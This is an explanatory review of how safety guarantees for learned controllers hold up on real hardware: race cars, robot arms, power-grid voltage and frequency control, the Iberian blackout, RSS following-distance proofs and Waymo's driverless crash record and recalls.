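Two methods from ETH Zurich learned on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind some tyres. Each method has a theorem guaranteeing that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within its limit in every episode. The cost measures the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so the car could touch them lightly and still count as safe.

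Wendl and colleagues tested their algorithm, which keeps a cautious policy as a backup, on a car. In five training runs, the cautious policy came from a simulator. The car eventually earned about twice as much reward as that policy, and on average it stayed within the safety limit throughout. In five more runs that started from a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, the car also stayed within the limit on average.

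The theorem assumes that the real dynamics always lie within the learned model's error band. On the car, the band came from the disagreement between several neural networks, with no proof that it was wide enough, so the result counts as "kept without the proof". The theorem also assumes that disturbances follow a bell curve. This may matter less, because in simulation costs stayed within their limits even when the team added uniform random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1.

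The other method draws many possible models of the car and accepts a policy only if it would be safe in all of them. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the proof works because, with enough models drawn from a Gaussian process, at least one is probably close to the truth. The required number is at least

M = ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n · (B²/2 + φ)))

where δ is the permitted chance that no model is close enough, n is the number of state dimensions, B is the familiar bound on the norm, and φ grows as the definition of "close" becomes stricter. The car has seven state dimensions. With B = 2, δ = 1% and φ set to zero, the formula already requires about 5.5 million models.

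The car used five neural networks. Vignola and colleagues state that this version is a heuristic not covered by the theorems, so the outcome is "not applicable". They also found that, in practice, far fewer models were enough than the formula requires. Over three training runs of 75 episodes each, the average cost stayed within its limit and the car improved on its starting policy. A comparison version that used only the average of the networks' cost predictions had higher costs, which supports requiring safety in every model.

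The two trials are not independent confirmations. Vignola and colleagues followed the earlier experiment's set-up, and several researchers worked on both.

### Fewer unsafe events without a theorem

*SEVI* reports a USB-insertion trial of a method that has no theorem, and it states that the method cannot guarantee zero violations. Unsafe events included too much contact force and entry into a forbidden area above the motherboard. One network estimates the risk of each proposed action and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or there is too little evidence, a recovery policy trained on 200 human demonstrations takes over.

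Over three three-hour sessions per method, SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per session and the SQRL baseline averaged 35. This is the reported 57.1% reduction, from about one event every five minutes to one every 12. Both methods used the same recovery policy, so the difference comes from when each method used it. SEVI's final policy also succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 68% for SQRL's.

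The improvement is convincing even with only three sessions, because the standard deviation between sessions was just three or four events. The improvement may not carry over fully to new surroundings. When the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the network detected 57% of unsafe attempts, down from 82% under familiar conditions.

| Trial | Promise | Relevant check or measurement | Runs and violations | Outcome |
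|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard filter | Never leaves the safe set | Updates every 0.167 s, where the theorem needs continuous ones | One flight, which left the set | Broken |
| Drone, penalty or rotated set | Never leaves the safe set | As above | One flight each, no violations | Kept without the proof |
| Drone, straight edges | Never leaves the new set | As above | One flight, with brief, minor violations | Broken |
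| Arm with joint-limit filter | Never exceeds a limit | Settings chosen by experiment | No violations | Kept without the proof |
| Humanoid with joint-limit filter | Never exceeds a limit | Settings chosen by experiment | 0.80 violations per second | Broken |
| Car, cautious policy in reserve | Expected cost within its limit | Collision costs from motion tracking | Ten training runs, average cost within the limit | Kept without the proof |
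| Car, sampled models | Expected cost within its limit | Model fitted to 25,000 recorded steps | Three training runs, average cost within the limit | Not applicable |
| USB insertion | None | Thresholds set with 100 recorded attempts | Three sessions, 15 unsafe events in each on average | Not applicable |

None of these trials counts as "kept as proved". The humanoid and drone runs by Mestres and colleagues don't count either, and neither do the successful hardware runs of safe Bayesian optimization with a fixed β.

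### How much a few clean runs can show

The rule of three is inaccurate for very small samples, but the exact equation, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, still works. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as 95% after one clean run, 63% after three, 45% after five, 26% after ten and about 10% after 30.

For a learning method, the relevant sample size is often the number of training runs, because episodes within a run share data and a model. In the trial by Vignola and colleagues, the race car drove 225 episodes across three training runs. If the episodes had been independent and all free of failures, they would have shown a failure rate below about 1.3%. But three training runs provide little evidence about how often training goes wrong.

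An average over so few runs can also hide a failure. The cost limit in that trial was 15. Three runs with costs of 5, 5 and 30 would average 13.3 and appear safe, although one had twice the permitted cost.

Comparisons between methods have the same problem. *ORN-CBF* (2025) reports that two learned barrier filters succeeded in all their runs on a small ground robot, while three predictive controllers succeeded in 20%, 40% and 70%. If each figure came from ten runs, and a filter and the best controller were equally reliable, all three failures would still occur in the controller's runs about one time in ten. The gap between 100% and 20% would be much harder to explain by chance.

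A small trial is better at revealing a fault, as the single flight with the standard drone filter did.

### A contest from simulation to hardware

The results so far come from the teams that developed the methods. A contest is a more independent test. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes one held at a robotics conference in 2022. Teams from anywhere in the world wrote a controller in simulation, and the organizers flew it on a real Crazyflie drone at the University of Toronto. The controller had to fly the drone through a series of gates and stop it at a target without being given the drone's exact mass or, until the drone came close, the exact position of each gate. An attempt succeeded only if the drone hit nothing and broke no constraints.

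The organizers first checked the simulator by flying seven test controllers 30 times each. The real and simulated paths differed by less than five centimetres on average. This is a useful check of the dynamics, but a filter's proof needs a bound on the worst error, which an average does not provide. The contest also set no hard limit on computing time, so slow controllers could do well in simulation and worse on the drone. A theorem that ignores delays would not account for this gap either.

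The contest was open to reinforcement learning, but a team from the University of Science and Technology of China finished in the top three with a mostly conventional design. It planned a smooth path around the obstacles and corrected it as the gates came into view. It used a neural network, trained on 16 flights, only to estimate how far the drone's mass differed from the expected value. The scoring rewarded safe and fast flights, whether or not the controller had a proof. No contest appears to test on hardware whether the assumptions of safe-learning theorems hold.

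### What commercial robots rely on

Commercial robot arms that work near people generally rely on protections that do not depend on how the program chooses the arm's movements. The international standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 describe the main ones. An emergency stop halts the arm when someone presses a button. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops it as a person approaches. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the arm can hit or squeeze someone. Before the arm goes into use, engineers measure its stopping time and contact forces.

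If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm needs half a second to detect the person and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres before it stops. The arm is also moving, so it must begin to stop when the person is more than 0.8 metres away. If they do make contact, the arm's kinetic energy depends on the square of its speed. An arm with an effective moving mass of four kilograms has 2 joules at one metre per second, but only 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed.

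Engineers can apply the same limits to learned policies. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) slows an arm along the policy's planned path instead of changing the path. In its contact mode, the energy limit depends on which part of a person's body the arm might hit. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the arm completed its task significantly more often with this filter than with a barrier-function filter, and the braking had no significant effect on the policy's performance.

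These protections also depend on assumptions, for example that the sensor detects every person and the brakes work. But engineers can test them directly with a stopwatch and a force gauge, and retraining the policy does not invalidate the results as long as the arm, its tools and its load stay the same. This makes them easier to audit than a norm bound or the error of a neural network.

Automatic shutdowns suit fixed arms better than walking robots. A stopped arm usually stays where it is, but a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone. When the H1 humanoid received commands to walk fast, it could exceed its limits and shut down. The filter by Muraccioli and colleagues kept it running longer by preventing those shutdowns.

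## Power grids: voltage and frequency control

A robot arm can often stop when something goes wrong, but stopping a power grid is itself a failure, so grid controllers have to keep the system running within limits, above all on frequency and voltage.

Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is 50 in Europe. It is nearly the same across a grid. It falls when consumers draw more power than generators supply and rises when they draw less. Voltage varies from place to place, and a common standard allows it to deviate by at most 5% from its rated value at each bus, or connection point. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without delivering any net energy. Supplying reactive power at a bus raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

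Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can adjust active and reactive power very quickly. Conventional generators usually adjust their output in proportion to the frequency deviation, but an inverter can follow almost any rule, so researchers train neural networks to find better ones. The main danger is instability, in which an overreacting controller turns a small deviation into growing swings.

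### From an energy function to the shape of a controller

A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from rest, much as height does for a ball in a bowl. If it keeps falling until the system reaches its resting point, the system must settle there. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, use one to work out which frequency controllers are stable. Each controller measures the frequency deviation ω at its own bus and reduces the power it supplies by u(ω). The function is, apart from a small correction term,

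V = ½ Σ M(ω − ω*)² + W

where M is the inertia at each bus, ω* is the deviation at which the whole grid can settle, and W is the energy stored in the angles between buses. An angle here is the lead or lag of one bus's alternating voltage relative to another's. V then changes at the rate

−Σ D(ω − ω*)² − Σ (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*))

where D is the natural damping, which is positive. The second sum cannot be negative if u rises with frequency, because its two brackets then always have the same sign. The proof therefore gives a rule about shape: the controller's curve must rise from left to right and pass through zero.

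Cui and colleagues build this rule into the network. The network's output is piecewise linear, and the slope of each segment is a running sum of the network's weights, which the training program keeps positive. The rule holds throughout training, however noisy the gradient estimates are, and engineers do not need to know the properties of the lines. In simulations with a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof, these controllers remained stable, while networks without the rule could become unstable.

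Voltage controllers that act in steps also need an upper limit on their slope, because they can overshoot. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, describe the voltage deviations v by

v(t+1) = v(t) − X · u(v(t))

where u is the amount by which each inverter reduces its reactive power and X is the sensitivity matrix. Each entry of X gives the effect of reactive power at one bus on the voltage at another. Small deviations die out if every controller's slope is above zero and below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of X. This eigenvalue is the most by which the grid can amplify any pattern of reactive power changes.

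A single limit for all buses can be needlessly strict. In the paper's three-bus example, a feeder bus supplies two buses that have controllers. There λ is about 1.0, so under a single limit both controllers' slopes must stay below 2.0. The theorem also allows a different limit for each controller, and choosing the two limits to maximise their product gives about 7.3 and 1.5. On a simulated 33-bus network, controllers with individual limits had an average cost of 0.36, compared with 0.38 for a single limit and 0.44 for the best linear controllers. A neural network trained without a slope limit produced very large oscillations.

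### One bus, before and after switching

With a single bus, λ is the sensitivity. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5, the controller has a constant slope, or gain, of 3, and the voltage is 4% too high. The controller reduces reactive power by 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 units, which lowers the voltage by 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, or 6%. The voltage is now 2% too low. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the deviation halves and changes sign. The squared deviation, which serves as the Lyapunov function, falls to a quarter of its value at every step.

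Suppose operators switch a line out of service and power reaches the bus by a longer route, which raises the sensitivity to 0.8. The factor becomes 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4, so the deviation grows by 40% at each step. The limit on the gain has dropped from 2/0.5 = 4 to 2/0.8 = 2.5, which is below the controller's gain of 3.

| Sensitivity | Gain | Measurements | Deviation after one, two and three steps, starting from +4% |
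|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | Current | −2%, +1%, −0.5% |
| 0.8 | 3 | Current | −5.6%, +7.8%, −11.0% |
| 0.8 | 2 | Current | −2.4%, +1.4%, −0.9% |
| 0.5 | 3 | One step late | +4%, −2%, −8% |

A gain of 2 is stable before and after the switch. The last row shows that a delay can be as harmful as a change in the network. If each measurement arrives one step late, the limit on the gain at a sensitivity of 0.5 falls from 4 to 2. Su and colleagues list such delays among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real grids, where some emergency controls must respond within 100 to 300 milliseconds.

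Voltage can be unstable and still stay within its limit. If the inverter in the second row could change its reactive power by at most 0.05 units per step, the voltage would typically swing about 2% to either side of its target. It would stay within the 5% standard but never settle, so the theorem's guarantee would not hold.

### What the proofs assume

The voltage theorem relies on four assumptions about the network:

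- **Linearised flow.** Voltage changes in proportion to power. On a real grid the relationship is curved, so the sensitivity depends on how heavily loaded the lines are.
- **A tree-shaped network.** The equations are a standard model for local networks that branch out from a substation without forming loops. High-voltage transmission grids have many loops.
- **Known lines.** Engineers must know X to set the slope limits. Cui and colleagues suggest estimating it from smart-meter data, which may arrive only once a day, so the estimate can be out of date for hours after a switch.
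- **Available reactive power.** The model limits how much an inverter can change its output in one step but puts no limit on its total output.

In *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022) criticise two earlier reinforcement learning methods with stability guarantees for ignoring the limits on reactive power. In their design, a neural network picks a target within the inverter's limits, and the inverter moves a fraction ε of the way towards it at each step. The system settles from any starting point if ε is below both 1 and 2/(‖X‖L + 1)², where ‖X‖ is the size of the sensitivity matrix and L is the steepest slope of the neural network. With a slope of 3, ε must stay below 0.32 at a sensitivity of 0.5 and below 0.17 at 0.8, so this proof also depends on knowing the electrical properties of the lines.

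The stability proof uses linearised power-flow equations, but the tests used the full equations in a simulation of 37 buses and five solar generators. The neural networks were trained to imitate optimal solutions rather than by reinforcement learning, though the proof does not depend on the training method.

Even with enough reactive power to stay stable, a grid can settle at an unacceptable voltage. If solar output pushes the voltage 8% too high and the inverters can lower it by only 2%, the voltage settles 6% too high. Yuan and colleagues accept that this can happen and train their controllers to use all available reactive power when it does. Frequency control has the same problem because the stable value ω* may lie outside the operator's limits.

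The frequency theorem requires less information about the grid, but it assumes that lines lose no energy, that voltages stay at their rated values and that the angle across every line is less than 90 degrees. Cui and colleagues state that the grid settles from any starting point within this angle limit. But their energy argument works only while the angles stay within the limit, and a large enough difference in frequency between two regions would push them past it.

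### Wrong line data and lost lines

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how learned controllers cope with errors in the grid model used to train them. Despite the title, the tests took place in simulation, and the controllers had no stability guarantee. The team trained them on models with an error of 8% or 20% in the impedance of one line, or random errors of up to 20% in every line, then tested them on the correct model. On a 200-bus grid, one type of controller still performed almost as well as possible, usually correcting the voltage in a single step.

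On a tree-shaped network, lowering the slope limits by a sixth would let a proof cover errors of this size. The sensitivities are sums of line reactances, the part of impedance that matters here, so if no reactance is more than 20% above its recorded value, λ is at most 20% higher than calculated. This margin would not cover the switch in the one-bus example, which raised the sensitivity by 60%. To cover such changes, engineers would have to calculate λ for each planned arrangement of the network and use the largest value.

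Shi and colleagues also removed lines, using a model of the New England grid from its operator, ISO New England. They simplified the model from about 21,000 buses to 1,200. They trained the controller on 20 outages of one or two lines, then tested it on ten new outages across 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltage in one step every time.

This is encouraging, but ten outages are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, they would show with 95% confidence only that the controller fails on fewer than about 26% of outages, no matter how many scenarios the team ran for each. The simulator also calculated only the steady state after each action, so the tests could not reveal fast oscillations before the grid settled.

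### A run-time check on line loading

Shields can also keep lines from overheating. The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would carry more than its permitted load. It does not check frequency or voltage. Malik describes safety as a "runtime invariant", a property that holds whatever the policy does.

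The results contradict this description. In tests on a 14-bus grid that had just lost a line, the highest line loading averaged 1.14 times the limit, even though the shield rejected about 24 actions per episode. Without the shield, the highest loading averaged 1.21 times the limit, and the grid survived for 50 steps instead of 158. The shield helped, but its guarantee would count as "broken" on a deployed system.

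The failure occurs because the shield checks only one step ahead. When the shield rejects an action, the program does nothing instead, but after a line fails, doing nothing can leave the other lines overloaded. A shield computed by working backwards from the dangerous states would keep the grid in states where a safe action is always available, provided that the model included the outage.

A different policy, which chose from a short list of network changes, kept the average peak at 0.85 and lasted all 200 steps. The shield intervened only about once every four episodes, so most of the improvement came from the policy. These numbers may be unreliable, because the paper still contains a note to its author to replace the placeholder figures.

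### Field trials

Su and colleagues list six real deployments, none of which tested voltage or frequency control on a grid, with or without a safety guarantee. They involved turbines, coal-fired plants, and cooling or ventilation in buildings and data centres. Two of the cooling projects reported energy savings of about 9% to 13%.

None of the six has a reported hard guarantee from its learning method, since DeepThermal, the only one identified as safe reinforcement learning, relies on a soft penalty. In Google's data centres, a local control system checks each setting before using it, regardless of how the learner chose it. The review also mentions a study on a real building that used a shield to keep the indoor temperature within limits.

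Trials on buildings are easier to arrange than trials on grids because a mistake usually affects only one site. Su and colleagues report that grid regulators typically demand strong theoretical guarantees and thorough validation, which are hard to provide with current methods. They also note that Lyapunov functions are hard to construct for large systems. The list contains no field evidence for the stability theorems, though it may miss unpublished trials.

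### The Iberian blackout as a check on the assumptions

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity. The blackout did not involve a learning controller, but it shows how a grid under stress can depart from the conditions that stability proofs assume. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the collapse to several interacting factors rather than one root cause.

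Two episodes of oscillation preceded the blackout, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. One, at 0.63 cycles per second, came from power converters in southern Spain. In the other, at 0.2 cycles per second, distant parts of the European grid swung against each other. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that influence fades quickly with distance. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage.

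Soon after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. They operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their active power. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power at full output absorbs only 10 at half output, even if the voltage is already too high. The voltage rose further, and generators began to disconnect to protect themselves. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher. Within about 80 seconds, the grid had lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation.

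| Assumption in the proofs | Finding about the blackout |
|---|---|
| Every controller responds to voltage, with a slope above zero | Renewable plants at a fixed power factor did not respond to voltage at all |
| Reactive power is available when needed | Operators switched reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and the rest came too late |
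| Equipment follows the control rule | Some conventional generators did not provide the required reactive power |
| The network and its equipment stay the same | Generators disconnected in a cascade, some of them below the voltage they were supposed to withstand |
| Voltages stay at their rated values | Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts at times on the 400-kilovolt grid, almost 9% above the rated value |
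| Angles between connected buses stay below 90 degrees | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19 |

The comparison is limited because the voltage theorem concerns local, tree-shaped networks, whereas the cascade spread through a transmission grid with loops. A blackout is also an extreme case, so it shows that these assumptions can fail together but not how often they hold on an ordinary day. If five assumptions each failed independently 1% of the time, all five would fail together 0.00000001% of the time. In Spain, one failure led to the next, so multiplying separate probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk.

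Equipment can meet its specification and still fail to protect the grid. Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but its designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, and the cascade began with high voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that even much more inertia would not have kept the grid synchronized. A frequency controller with a correct stability proof would have had the same weakness, because the proof assumes constant voltage.

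The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends switching reactors automatically and, wherever possible, having generators respond to voltage instead of using a fixed power factor. Responding to voltage would give their controllers a slope above zero, as the voltage theorem requires. The upper limit on the slope would also matter more, because many plants reacting to the same rise in voltage can overcorrect if engineers tuned them for a network that has since changed.

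## Autonomous driving: proofs about distance and manoeuvres

Proofs about power grids start from physical laws, but no such law predicts what another driver will do next, so proofs about automated driving assume limits on how other road users behave. Most of the driving proofs guarantee only that the car will not cause a crash, not that it will never be in one.

### A formula for the following distance

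Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

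To follow the first rule, the car needs a gap that is large enough even if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The smallest safe gap is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the following car, w is the speed of the lead car and ρ is the response time. The following car may accelerate at up to a before it responds and then brakes at b or more, while the lead car brakes at B or less. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

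Suppose both cars are moving at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The following car could travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s before it responds, and would then need another 55.1 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 40.4 metres. If the lead car can instead brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres and the safe gap is 45.4 metres. A following car that kept a gap of only 40.4 metres could then hit the lead car at about 6.3 m/s.

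When the gap falls below d, the car must carry out the RSS "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided the lead car neither brakes harder than B nor rolls backwards. With several cars nearby, the program calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest.

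Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formalize the legal duty to take reasonable care. If all road users followed the rules and stayed within the assumed limits, there would be no crashes. The theorem does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a busy highway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. A rule against entering such situations would keep the car off the road.

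*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked part of this reasoning by computer, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following RSS do not collide along the direction of the lane. The proof does not cover sideways movement. The paper then compiles the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and measures how well the model agrees with a driving simulator.

### Computing every position that others could reach

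Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich checks each manoeuvre while the car is driving. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from this group, explains why verifying a learned policy in advance is impractical. Engineers would have to work out every traffic situation that could occur, and start again after every update to the policy. An online check deals only with the situation the car is in. It typically works as follows:

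1. For each road user nearby, the program computes every position that the person or vehicle could reach in the next few seconds without breaking traffic rules or exceeding assumed limits on speed and acceleration.
2. It takes the manoeuvre that the policy proposes and adds a fallback, such as braking to a stop in the lane.
3. It checks that the car would never overlap with any of the computed positions.
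4. If the check succeeds, the car starts the manoeuvre. If the check fails or takes too long, the car carries out the fallback that the program verified in the previous cycle.

The computed sets grow quickly. A car moving at 10 m/s that can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s² will be between 6 and 11.5 metres further on after one second, and between about 6 and 26 metres after two. The assumption of legal behaviour keeps these sets manageable. Without it, the check would have to cover an oncoming car entering the wrong lane at any moment, and hardly any manoeuvre on a two-way road would pass.

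Krasowski considers models of other road users harder to obtain than a model of the car itself, which engineers can fit to recorded trajectories. Safety is also difficult to define. If the definition is too loose, the program may be able to verify only trivial actions, such as standing still at a junction.

In 2020, Althoff's group tested a verifier of this kind on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even when its planner ignored all other road users. This is good evidence that the verifier works, but recorded road users cannot react to the car, so the test does not show how people would respond to sudden braking. Krasowski's tests on hardware showed that two general methods could run in real time, as the theory assumes.

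An auditor could also use recordings to test the main assumption, by counting how often a road user left the computed set, such as when someone ran a red light.

### Cruise control with a verified model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) studied adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Its method, justified speculative control, derives two monitors from a machine-checked proof. One permits only actions that the proof covers, and the other checks the model at run time, as in Fulton and Platzer's later work.

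As long as the observations match the model, the proof covers both learning and the resulting policy. If they don't match, the method lets the learner choose any action, because a wrong model is a poor guide to which actions are safe. The learner then earns reward for returning to conditions the model describes. In preliminary experiments with a simple cruise-control model, the monitors helped the learner find safe policies faster. When the model was wrong, the extra reward reduced the number of unsafe states.

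A monitor can detect a false assumption only after something has contradicted it. In the RSS example, it might detect almost at once that the lead car is braking at 10 m/s² instead of 8, but the gap would already be five metres too short. The following car could still avoid a crash by braking at about 4.4 m/s² instead of the assumed minimum of 4, but the proof doesn't assume that it can brake that hard.

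### Slopes, ice and sensor errors

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which came from a project funded by Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, found that the RSS formula can miss a collision when the following car has the better brakes. The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the following car brakes at 8 m/s² while the lead car brakes at 4, the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the following car would get about 1.9 metres closer to the lead car before it became the slower of the two. The original proof assumes that the following car brakes less hard than the lead car, so the theorem is correct, but a program that used the formula without checking this condition could cause a crash. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula for this case.

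The harder problem is finding the right numbers for the formula. Brakes fade when they overheat, tyres wear, and on a downhill slope the brakes must also work against gravity. The lead car may have better brakes or tyres than the model allows for. The table shows the effect of such errors in the example if the car keeps the original gap of 40.4 metres.

| Error | Gap needed | Speed of impact |
|---|---|---|
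| A sensor reads the lead car's speed as 20 m/s when it is 19 | 42.8 m | 4.4 m/s |
| The lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m | 6.3 m/s |
| A 10% downhill slope takes 1 m/s² from both cars' braking | 55.2 m | 9.4 m/s |
| The car's own brakes provide 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 58.8 m | 10.5 m/s |
| The lead car stops instantly, for example by hitting a fallen boulder | 65.4 m | 14.1 m/s |

A car needs far more extra following distance when its own braking weakens by 1 m/s² than when the lead car brakes 2 m/s² harder. Bends can weaken braking this much because tyres use the same grip for turning and braking. If a wet road provides 6 m/s² of grip in total and a bend takes up 5, only about 3.3 m/s² is left for braking.

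A single following distance that is safe in all conditions would have to be very long. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s under 42 combinations of braking limits. When the following car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the lead car at no more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, the safe gap is 40.5 metres. When the following car is on ice and the lead car has excellent grip, it is up to 727 metres.

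Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car may operate into many small regions, such as "flat and dry" or "steep with possible ice". Each region has its own limits and proof, and the car chooses between them using maps, weather data and what it observes. The proof holds whenever the chosen region matches the real conditions. Engineers can measure how often the car chooses the wrong region and test the worst case for each region on a track, though Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might look like "shuffling uncertainty around". It doesn't help if the road unexpectedly turns to ice while the car is braking.

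Part of this criticism already appears in the original RSS paper, which states that the proof fails if the lead car brakes harder than assumed, and that the braking limits should differ on wet or icy roads. Assuming a very high limit for the lead car would be safer, but the following car would then have to treat every vehicle in front as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose reasonable values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites a later version that allows for uncertain perception and a study that calibrated the model with data from everyday driving.

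IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users that a safety model should consider, such as how hard a lead car may brake, but it does not set their values. Two manufacturers could both follow it while one kept a gap of 40.4 metres and the other 45.4 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose handling sensing errors by using at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would suffice to validate the sensing. A shared cause of failure would undermine this calculation, as in the Iberian blackout. If each of two subsystems failed in one hour out of 100,000, independent failures would coincide only once in ten billion hours. If just 1% of the failures had a shared cause, such as heavy rain, both subsystems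 would fail together about once in ten million hours.

### The crash record of driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the longest public record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, regardless of who was at fault. The company puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

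In an outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the study covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes, although Austin was an exception to the overall pattern. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.

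The comparison is imperfect because companies must report crashes under different rules from human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used mandatory federal reports for Waymo's crashes and police records for human drivers' crashes. Even so, underreporting would have to be very uneven to explain a gap this large.

These figures are strong evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers do, but they do not test a proof. Waymo does not present its fleet as an application of RSS or set-based verification, so the outcome for those theorems is "not applicable". The mileage is also too small to establish RSS's target of one fatality per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about nine million hours. By the rule of three, confirming the target rate would take about 330 times as much driving, with no fatalities and essentially the same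 software throughout.

### Would a proof have prevented the failures?

Waymo's cars have also failed in ways that barely affect crash rates. The table shows how a proof that the car will not cause a collision applies to each failure, and what engineers would have to add to cover it.

| Failure | Would a collision proof cover it? | What engineers would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, from September 2025 | No | A rule to stay stopped while the bus's stop arm is out |
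| Blocking streets during a power cut, December 2025 | No, since a stationary car satisfies the proof | A requirement to keep traffic moving |
| Hitting a child near a school, January 2026 | Only if the child's movements stayed within its assumptions | A justified limit on how suddenly a pedestrian can appear |
| Driving into flood water, April 2026 | No | A rule that treats deep water as an obstacle |
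| Entering closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026 | Only for collisions with people and objects the car detected | A rule against entering, and reliable recognition of closures |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals, recalled November 2026 | No | A rule to obey, and reliable recognition of gestures |

The school-bus failure is the strongest argument for a broader proof. Waymo's explanation appears in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars stopped or began to stop for the bus, but drove on after their software wrongly classified them as blocking it or another priority vehicle. The cause was a change in how the software predicted other road users' actions, combined with an older feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic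 citations but no collisions. A shield could have kept the cars stationary until the bus retracted its stop arm, provided that they detected the arm. Krasowski's thesis includes methods for rules of this kind, though its main example of provable rule compliance concerns ships.

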